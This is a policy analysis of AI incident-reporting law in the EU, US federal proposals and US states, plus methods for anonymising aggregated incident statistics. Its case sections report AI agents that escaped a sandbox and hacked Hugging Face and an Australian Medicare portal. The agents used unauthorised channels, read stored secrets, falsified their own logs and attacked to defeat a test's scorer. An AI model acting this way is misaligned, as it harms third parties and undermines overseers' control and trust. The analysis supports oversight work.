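Article 55 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must, "without undue delay", track serious incidents and report relevant information about them, with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

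Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a power grid. The company that provides the system reports an incident to the authority of the country where it happened. In November 2026 the rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This covers much smaller harms than the American laws do. For example, a hiring system that illegally sorted one applicant pool by race could qualify, whereas California's loss-of-control branch requires a death or an injury. But the EU definition omits deception of the developer, which California covers before anyone is hurt. The Commission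 has issued draft guidelines and a reporting template. The passage that PYMNTS quotes defines incidents generally by their "actual or potential negative consequences", but guidelines cannot make a potential harm a serious incident if the Act requires an actual one.

Article 73 gives a provider two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident. Within these limits, it should report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. It must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

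The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with Article 55. It sets the same deadlines of two, ten and 15 days, and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. A signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. If a grid operator's AI system failed on June 1 because of a flaw in the underlying model, and the developer learned of its model's role that day, its first report would be due by June 3 and an update by July 1 at the latest. If it resolved the incident on July 10, its final report, explaining the cause in full, would be due by September 8.

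The code's preamble states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Like the disclaimer medical device makers print on their forms, this statement does not keep the report's contents out of court or prevent a fine.

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of what they receive, particularly trade secrets and source code. It still lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings, and it does not override duties to provide information under criminal law. The Act has no safe harbour for mistaken reports, but the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose AI only if the infringement was intentional or negligent, so a mistake that a careful company could have made should not lead to a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 billion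 in turnover would risk up to €300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

### The White House asks for immediate disclosure

In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force, told AI developers to report any incident with their models immediately and to repair the damage promptly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had submitted visa applications to a live government website during a test. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

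Unlike a statute, a task force's statement does not create a legal duty, though developers that want the administration's goodwill may comply anyway. Until the reporting process exists, they cannot know which incidents it covers, what a report must contain or who may use the report.

The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises its operator's measures for limiting the task or keeping humans in charge. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those caused primarily by an attacker's hidden instructions.

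The practices also define a control near miss, an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and set up channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to the three agencies. They recommend that developers preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. The federal guidance goes far beyond what any state requires, but it is voluntary.

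### A bill with stronger protection and a wider duty

In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would make much of this compulsory. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. The Secretary could shorten that deadline and would have to require faster reports of imminent or ongoing risks. LegiScan (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor of the bill, H.R. 9477, which was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

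The bill covers a model's attempts to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also covers attempted thefts of weights that had a credible chance of success. Developers would have to report some dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to speed up the development of biological weapons, even if nothing had gone wrong. The bill covers near misses only if luck or a third party, rather than the developer's own safeguards, prevented serious harm. The near-miss clause would not apply if a developer's monitor caught an agent in time, though the developer might still have to report the agent's attempt to evade oversight.

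Supplemental reports would be required as material information became available. The Secretary would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report that described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

In return, the bill offers protection that the state laws lack. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. They could still use it to respond to a danger, and the Secretary could use it to enforce the reporting duty. A plaintiff or prosecutor who obtained the same facts independently could rely on them. The Secretary could share reports with law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but the restrictions would still apply to the shared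 information.

The "Good-faith reporting" section requires the Secretary to design rules that help developers report in time, including when facts are incomplete, but it creates no presumption of good faith and no immunity for mistakes. The Secretary would consider culpability and good-faith efforts to comply when setting a penalty. The maximum is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate offence, so failing to report for ten days could cost a developer up to $20 million.

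In July 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four other sponsors introduced a bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, whose full title ends with the word "Reporting". *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as the frontier-oversight core of a 269-page discussion draft.

### If a federal rule replaces the state reports

Each state law lets a developer comply by following a federal standard that the state has recognised as at least substantially equivalent. The standard can be a law or a guidance document. If California recognised voluntary guidance and a developer declared that it would follow it, breaching the guidance would violate SB 53. The October practices could become binding in this way only if their reporting terms were equivalent to California's and Cal OES chose to recognise them.

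Moran's bill would probably be strict enough for California, since its seven-day deadline is shorter than California's 15 days. It would be less likely to meet New York's or Illinois's requirements unless the Secretary shortened the deadline to about 72 hours. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits, which the bill does not include.

California does not require the federal standard to include reporting to the state, so Cal OES might stop receiving reports from developers that switch to that standard. New York avoids this by requiring those developers to send its office a copy of any report they make to federal authorities. Under Moran's bill, though, the office might be unable to base an enforcement case on that copy.

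## Two AI incidents of 2026 as tests of the rules

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got past the blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and read non-public files. In July, other OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Australia had no mandatory reporting of AI incidents, and California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack. The two cases therefore show what a developer does when it can decide whom to tell and when.

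### Who knew what, and when

The Hugging Face dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. Most of the Medicare dates come from government emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian Parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges these messages day by day.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11–13 | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) |
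| OpenAI's discovery | Alert on July 19, link to Hugging Face on July 20 | By August 12 |
| Notice to the affected party | July 20 | September 10 |
| Notice to governments | European Commission, before OpenAI's public statement | The same email, since the affected party was a government agency |
| First public statement | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 | Australia's prime minister on September 24 |
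| Fuller account | August 26 | Testimony on October 6, documents on November 23 |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the breach, but Hugging Face had announced the breach four days earlier. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

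Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, had not noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack, then took at least 29 days to tell the agency.

### Did California's definition cover the attack?

Three of the four branches of California's "critical safety incident" require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, rule these out because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. That leaves a model's deception of its own developer. Arnold and Llerena divide this branch into three elements, all of which an incident must meet:

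- **Deception to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, which may amount to deception. But they may simply have used every means available. In July, the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **No evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** The attack took place during an evaluation, but one that measured hacking skill in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably meets this element, because as far as they knew the test was not meant to produce an attack on a real company.
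- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest element to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's capabilities raise the potential consequences of its actions, and an intrusion with small losses is far removed from one that kills dozens of people.

Evidence published a month later strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive. OpenAI had let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, another research group, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes extensive efforts by the agents to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked entries, all on a small scale. A developer could still argue that the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, and that a scorer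 is not part of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

The risk element remains doubtful, but the case for it is stronger than Arnold and Llerena allow. California's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, so the attack fell short only in scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world. That phrase is not a legal test, but having used it publicly, OpenAI would find it awkward to maintain that the incident had revealed no material increase in risk.

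Californian officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes the stricter bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the attack.

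California's law excludes a model's deceptive behaviour from reporting only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a model that deceives its developer during an unrelated test could still trigger a report. Some press accounts make the law look narrower. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

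Snow gave his view 16 days before METR published its findings on the faked records. The timing illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the definition. Officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer until they have the facts, but the definition requires the developer to supply those facts only if the model did deceive it.

### What OpenAI told Brussels

On July 31, a European Commission official said that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, had each informed the Commission before disclosing its incident publicly (TVN24, *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*). If that is right, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of linking its agents to Hugging Face. The official described the contact as bilateral and said the Commission would check whether more formal steps were needed,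 which suggests that OpenAI had not yet filed a formal incident report.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required the attack to be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Other experts dispute that the Act applies, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

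OpenAI's handling of two other incidents suggests that the threshold is unclear in practice too. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report about the agents that took over a German wiki, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026). But a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

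The Commission could also ask for more information, whereas Cal OES had no report to follow up on. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission's AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and later sent both companies requests for information.

### How the account changed in five weeks

OpenAI published its first account on July 21, under a heading about partnering with Hugging Face to address the incident. OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and promised more detail. It added updates on July 28 and 29 and published its technical report on August 26, the same day as METR's.

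| Subject | First account, July 21 | Added or corrected later |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" | The second was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (July 28) |
| Other services | None mentioned | Agents also used four accounts on four other services (July 28) and broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company (August) |
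| Earlier warnings | None mentioned | Staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board and the internet in late May, and an alert on June 27 did not lead them to stop the test |
| Discovery | OpenAI's security team found the activity internally | The alert came six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it |
| Scale | Several models | About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, which reached 41 Hugging Face servers |
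| OpenAI's own systems | Agents moved through the research environment | Agents gained administrator access to a cluster and read 956 stored secrets |
| Motive | To steal the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked, according to METR |
| Concealment | None mentioned | Agents tried to falsify their own records |

The change of motive matters for prevention. If the agents wanted the solutions, a developer could reduce the temptation by keeping answers off the internet. But METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer for any task within hours, and attacked Hugging Face because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating. OpenAI's technical report still describes an attempt to steal solutions, while the summary it published that day comes closer to METR's explanation.

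OpenAI's statement that it discovered the activity internally was true of the July 19 alert, and the same post credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its own systems. But readers could not have learned from it that OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI has since explained that the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board. A regulator judging the candour of the July 21 post would also need to know whether the people who wrote it knew about the May and June warnings.

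Even the August reports omit the instructions that OpenAI gave its agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Arnold and Llerena had asked for these instructions in July, because the agents' behaviour would be less surprising if they had been under strong pressure to succeed at the test. The agreed scope of METR's investigation also excluded the earlier incidents in training, the damage to OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that, except where it says otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

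METR also knew that harsh findings might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and it acknowledges that this influenced its judgement in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

### An email to a public inbox

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, about eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on September 10, Australian time. The email came 83 days after the breach if both dates are given in the same country's time. The press widely reported 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, which counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

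In the email, OpenAI explained fairly frankly that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of internal program files and had created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. But it sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes.

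Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on September 15. That evening they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until September 19, nine days after OpenAI's email. The government was therefore responsible for most of the delay. A reporting law that named one recipient, with staff on duty, could have shortened it.

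Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon also said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports.

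OpenAI's voluntary scheme for public disclosure had not helped. The company launched it on September 16 with six incidents and left out the Medicare breach, which it had known about for five weeks. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. On September 18, Services Australia's information security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A victim may reasonably want time to repair its systems before the public hears of a breach, but it cannot start until the developer tells it.

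### Which deadlines would have run

The deadlines below would have applied if each incident had been reportable everywhere and the time had started to run when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on July 20 and documented the Medicare breach on August 12. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and the AI Incident Reporting Act was only a bill.

| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare |
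|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | July 23 | August 15 |
| EU code, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches | July 25 | August 17 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, seven days | July 27 | August 19 |
| California, 15 days | August 4 | August 27 |
| OpenAI's first notice to a government | By July 21 | September 10 |

OpenAI could easily have met any of these deadlines for the Hugging Face incident. California's form requires little more than a short statement of what happened, so the company could have filled in most of it from its July 21 post. The state would then not have learned about the warnings in May and June. Since California does not require an amended report, the state might have learned of them only from the public version on August 26.

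In the Medicare incident, OpenAI would have missed every deadline by at least two weeks. Even a report filed on time to California might not have reached the right people, because Cal OES has no duty to warn a foreign agency. None of these deadlines would have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI found the breach, because they all depend on what the developer knows or believes.

A rule that covered near misses could have started the reporting process before the attack on Hugging Face. On June 27, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to agents that were using a message board to move through its research network. A 72-hour deadline from that day would have expired on June 30, eleven days before the intrusion. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on July 12, in the middle of the intrusion. However, the responders did not think the activity was serious enough to stop the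 test, so they might not have reported it.

### What an anonymous entry would have hidden

If the Hugging Face attack had been reportable, an anonymised entry in California's first annual report might have read: "During internal testing, a developer's agents gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. Nobody was injured." Anyone who had followed the news would have thought of OpenAI at once. An entry on the Medicare breach that mentioned a foreign government's website would have been just as easy to recognise.

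Cal OES could have reported only "one incident of unauthorised access during testing". Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked real systems in tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the entry could have referred to any of three companies. But it would also have told readers far less than they already knew from the press.

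Once readers can identify the company, they can attribute anything new in the entry to it. Suppose OpenAI had never published the June 27 alert, and Cal OES had written that the developer's staff received a warning two weeks before the attack. Readers could still have held that fact against OpenAI, even if the entry left out its name. Outsiders had not heard of the Medicare breach until September 24, so before then an entry without the agency's name would probably have protected both parties. That protection would have ended when the prime minister spoke, whatever Cal OES had promised OpenAI.

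### Scope, timing and candour

California received no mandatory report of the Hugging Face attack because officials considered it outside the law's scope. A safe harbour might encourage some voluntary reports, but it does not create a duty to report incidents that the law's definition excludes. The same applies to the warnings in May and June, and to the Medicare breach, which happened in a country with no reporting duty.

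OpenAI emailed Services Australia too late, after 29 days. Kwon explained that the company wanted more facts first, which is the problem a brief first notice is meant to solve. Protection for honest mistakes in that notice might have made OpenAI more willing to send it. But Kwon did not cite fear of penalties or lawsuits, so his testimony is not evidence that wider legal protection would have led OpenAI to email sooner.

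Candour is harder to judge, because OpenAI disclosed damaging facts while already under scrutiny from state attorneys general. Axios notes that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier in the week of the August report. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announced that a coalition of 15 states was demanding transparency from the company. The threat of legal action did not stop OpenAI from publishing the missed warnings, but it may have affected what the company left out.

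Some of what OpenAI disclosed is now relevant to a lawsuit. California's suit of November 16 alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026) and seeks $2,500 per violation (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

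A safe harbour for errors in incident reports would not affect most of California's case against OpenAI, because the main allegation concerns how the company tested its models. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of misleading the public, but a safe harbour limited to reports filed with an authority would not cover a blog post.

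## Anonymity and aggregation with only a handful of developers

An unnamed report about a frontier model could have come from only a handful of companies, whereas an unnamed airline pilot's report to NASA could have come from any of thousands of people. Illinois will also publish a list of the large frontier companies. From January 2027, California must still summarise the incidents reported to it in "anonymized and aggregated" form. Statistical agencies have long faced this problem in industries dominated by a few companies and have rules for deciding when a total reveals too much.

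### Three rules for judging a total

A company that contributes to a total can subtract its own figure from it. If a region has only two mining companies and a statistical office publishes their combined turnover, each can work out the other's exactly. sdctools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide for statistical offices, uses this example to introduce three common rules:

- Under the minimum-count rule, the office withholds a total if too few respondents contributed to it. The usual minimum is three.
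- Under the dominance rule, it withholds a total if the largest contributors (often the top one or two) account for more than a set percentage of it.
- Under the p-percent rule, it subtracts the two largest contributions from the total and withholds the total if the remainder is less than p percent of the largest.

Under the p-percent rule, the office withholds a total X when X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are the largest and second-largest contributions. The second-largest contributor can make the closest estimate of x₁ by subtracting its own contribution from the total, which gives X − x₂. This estimate is too high by X − x₁ − x₂, so if the office publishes the total, the estimate is wrong by at least p percent of x₁.

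A dominance rule based only on the largest contribution can miss this danger. In an example from sdctools, the total is 100,000 and the two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. The largest is half the total, below a 90% limit. But the second company can subtract its own contribution from the total and estimate the largest at 51,000, which is 2% too high.

### What US energy statisticians do

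The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which publishes official US energy statistics, runs almost 50 surveys whose data the law protects. According to *Best Practices and Challenges in Performing Disclosure Reviews* (Kinyon, 2024), it mainly uses the p-percent rule, with a secret value of p for each survey. When EIA withholds one figure in a table, it may have to withhold others so that nobody can work out the first by subtraction.

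The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, a review of 14 US agencies, reports that EIA also required at least three respondents behind any published figure other than zero. But some energy industries had so few companies, or a few companies so large, that these rules would have removed much of the useful data. In those cases, EIA could propose to publish the figures without protection and invite comments. If it went ahead, it told companies when it surveyed them that a knowledgeable person might be able to estimate what they had reported.

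### Five developers, 14 incidents

Suppose five AI developers report incidents to an agency for a year. Developer A reports nine, B three, C and D one each, and E none, for a total of 14.

Four developers contributed incidents, so the total meets a minimum count of three contributors. Developer A's share is 64%, which is below a dominance limit of 90% but above the 60% limit that the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology reports for one agency in the Department of Agriculture.

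B subtracts its own three incidents from the total and learns that the other four developers had 11 between them. A therefore had at most 11, which is 22% above the true figure of nine. The three developers other than A and B had two incidents between them. If p is 30, the agency withholds the total because two is less than 30% of nine, or 2.7. If p is 20, the threshold is 1.8 and the agency publishes the total.

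sdctools advises agencies to keep p secret, and this example shows why. If B knew that p was 20, it could infer from the publication of the total that the remainder was at least 20% of A's figure. A's incidents plus another 20% of that number could then not exceed 11, so A had at most 9.17 incidents. Incidents come in whole numbers, so B's upper limit would be nine, which is exactly right. A state that wrote its value of p into a public regulation would make this calculation possible.

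B may also know about incidents at other developers. If C and D have each announced one, B can subtract those as well and again reach a limit of nine. A security consultant who worked for several developers could do the same. *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for British officials, identifies journalists looking for a story as another risk.

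A higher minimum count would not necessarily help. *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (2022) found that raising the minimum can increase the risk of disclosure as well as reduce it. With five developers, a minimum of ten would rule out every total, so legislators would get no numbers.

It is also unclear what the 14 would measure. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many. A's nine incidents might come from a single flaw that its monitors caught nine times, while C might have counted a similar series as one incident.

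### How a second source exposes one incident

Suppose the agency publishes the total of 14 incidents. Later, for a legislative hearing, it publishes a total of 13 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. D is the only one of the five developers below that revenue threshold, so anyone can subtract 13 from 14 and learn that D had one incident, even though neither document named D. Statisticians call this disclosure by differencing.

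A breakdown by type creates a similar problem. The 14 incidents might consist of ten cases of deception, three of loss of control and one theft of model weights. If the agency withholds the figure for theft but publishes the other figures and the total, readers can work it out by subtraction. The agency would have to withhold a second figure or combine two types. With only three types, either choice removes most of the detail.

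A news report can reveal who was involved in a case even if the agency's tables are consistent, as it would have with the Hugging Face attack. If a newspaper has reported that hackers stole C's model, and the agency mentions that the developer whose weights were stolen took 40 days to notice, readers can attribute the delay to C.

Written accounts are even harder to disguise. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a full description of an AI agent may include its memory, permissions, tool versions and the messages it exchanged. Engineers need such details to reproduce a failure, but a distinctive tool could identify the developer. An agency could remove enough details to hide C among five companies, but might leave too little to learn from.

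### How much random noise would be enough?

An agency could add a small amount of random noise to a total before publishing it. Differential privacy, which Ravi tested on electricity offers, sets the amount of noise so that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.7 when ε is 1.

The agency must first decide whether a "record" is one incident or everything that one developer reported. It then works out the most that one record could change the total, which is called the sensitivity. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of √2 × sensitivity ÷ ε.

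One incident can change the total by only one, but a developer can change it by as many incidents as it reports, so the agency needs to cap how many it will count from each developer. It must choose the cap before it sees the reports, because a cap of nine based on A's figure would reveal that figure. The table assumes a cap of ten and an ε of 1.

| What the agency hides | Sensitivity | Standard deviation of the noise | Range that contains 95% of possible published totals |
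|---|---|---|---|
| One incident | 1 | 1.4 | 11 to 17 |
| One developer's whole record | 10 | 14 | −16 to 44 |

With the smaller noise, the total is useful, and readers could not confidently tell whether it included a particular incident. But the guarantee weakens for a developer with many incidents. For A's nine together, the factor is e^9, or about 8,100, which gives A almost no protection. The larger noise protects A's whole record, but the published total could easily be negative. The agency could replace negative totals with zero, but readers would still learn almost nothing.

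The size of the noise does not depend on how many developers there are. With five companies and 14 incidents, a standard deviation of 14 is as large as the total. If 500 companies had reported 1,400 incidents under the same cap, it would be 1% of the total.

Anonymity would be weaker still if several states published separately. Suppose California, New York and Illinois received the same 14 reports and each added its own noise to the total to hide any one incident. A reader who averaged the three totals would cut the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 to 0.8, and the privacy guarantee would weaken from a factor of 2.7 to one of 20. To avoid this, the states would need to agree on a single noisy total.

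Kinyon also points out that people often want to see "real" data from the government, and that noise can hide genuine changes from one period to the next. If incidents rose from 14 to 20, for example, noise large enough to hide one developer's record would also hide the increase.

### Delay, broader categories, pooling and an intermediary

The agency has other options that don't involve false numbers.

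| Method | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delay publication | Weaknesses that the developer is still repairing | Early warning to others |
| Use broader categories | Rare incidents that would stand out | Patterns within a category |
| Pool several years | The year of an incident, and small yearly counts | Trends |
| Use an independent intermediary | Names and details, from rivals and perhaps from enforcers | Direct oversight, if the regulator cannot see the full reports |

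Delaying publication protects a figure only if the information goes out of date. In 2002 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed to stop withholding confidential electricity figures from its tables once they were three years old. Of the 19 sets of comments summarised in EIA's policy statement of January 2003, nine supported the plan and nine opposed it. Some opponents argued that where few companies contributed to a total, readers could work out one company's data, and that fuel prices and operating costs might have changed little in three years. EIA then limited the change to kinds of data that it no longer collected in confidence.

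Some details of an AI incident might stay sensitive longer than others. After three years, instructions for attacking a model that nobody uses any more may be almost useless, but evidence that managers ignored an alert could still interest a plaintiff.

Broader categories work best for disguising a single unusual case. If the agency combined loss of control and theft of weights into a group of four incidents, readers could not tell that exactly one was a theft. But engineers also could not tell whether thefts were increasing. FDA's summary reports on medical devices had a similar weakness, because a steady total could hide a growing cluster.

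Pooling several years of reports helps only if the developers' shares of the total change from year to year. If the five developers reported the same numbers for three years, the total would be 42, with 27 from A, nine from B and six from the other three. Six is less than 30% of A's figure, so an agency using the p-percent rule would still withhold the total. The shares may not change if one company has many more agents running than the others.

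An independent intermediary could receive the full reports and compare them before publishing anything, much as the proposed energy data hub would have checked gas trades. It might notice that A and C had the same flaw, which neither company could know alone. Developers might also report more frankly to it if the law kept the reports from enforcement officials. But readers could trace an account published by the intermediary to a developer just as easily as one published by the regulator. The intermediary's files would also be an attractive target, and the experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned of data leaks and attacks on the reporting system itself.

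### Three levels of access

The regulator, other developers and the public need different information, so an agency could give each a different version of an incident report. Suppose one of C's agents had write access to the storage holding its own activity log, and used that access to delete evidence that it had broken a rule.

The regulator would get the full report under C's name, with the surviving logs, so that it could check C's explanation and ask questions. Other government bodies might need it too. When EIA proposed to keep data on individual power plants confidential, staff at the FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, suggested giving state and federal agencies selective access to reduce the harm to oversight. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that a reporting system uncovers. But every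 extra copy could leak. To limit that risk, an AI regulator could make officials from other agencies read reports on its premises, much as the US Census Bureau lets approved researchers use some confidential records only inside secure centres.

Other developers would get a technical lesson without C's name. It might read: "An agent with write access to its own log deleted entries. Keep logs where agents cannot alter them." The lesson would also leave out the date, the product and the damage, because engineers can fix the same weakness elsewhere without those details.

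Some readers would still guess that the developer was C. The agency should therefore consider how much the lesson would harm C if everyone knew its source. Once C has moved its logs, the harm would probably be very small. But if the lesson described an attack that still worked on C's model, removing the name would do little to protect C. The agency could wait until C had fixed the problem, or warn only the developers with the same weakness.

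The public would get totals, with a note on what they count and what they leave out. In the example, an agency that applied the p-percent rule with p at 30 could not publish even the figure of 14. That is probably too cautious, because statisticians designed the rule for figures such as turnover, where the number itself is sensitive. In an incident report, the explanation is usually more sensitive than the count, and B would learn nothing about A's methods from knowing that A had at most 11 incidents. The agency could follow EIA's practice and warn developers in advance that others might be able to estimate their numbers. It is unclear whether California could do this, because SB 53 does not define "anonymized".

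### Should the public know which developer it was?

Totals would not help a hospital much in choosing between A's model and E's. It would want to know which company's agents had deleted their logs and what the company did about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. A buyer can't easily reward the safer company without knowing which one it is. Makers of cars and medical devices already appear by name in public databases of reports.

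Anonymity can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. If the agency announces that one unnamed developer lost its model weights, suspicion falls on all five, including E, which had no incidents. Readers will often be able to identify the company anyway, so the agency would be promising secrecy it could not reliably provide.

The main objection is that naming companies would make their reports less candid. Statistical agencies worry about this even when the law requires companies to answer. The Government Analysis Function warns that businesses may supply poor information if they don't trust officials to keep it safe, and sdctools makes the same point about compulsory surveys. Bournazian, in *Survey Respondents' Perceptions on Data Confidentiality and Data Sharing*, calls confidentiality "vital" to the trust between EIA and the companies it surveys. These are warnings from experienced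 officials, not measurements of what happens when an agency publishes names. They also mostly concern ordinary business data. An AI incident report may describe the company's own failings, so the company could be more tempted to hold back.

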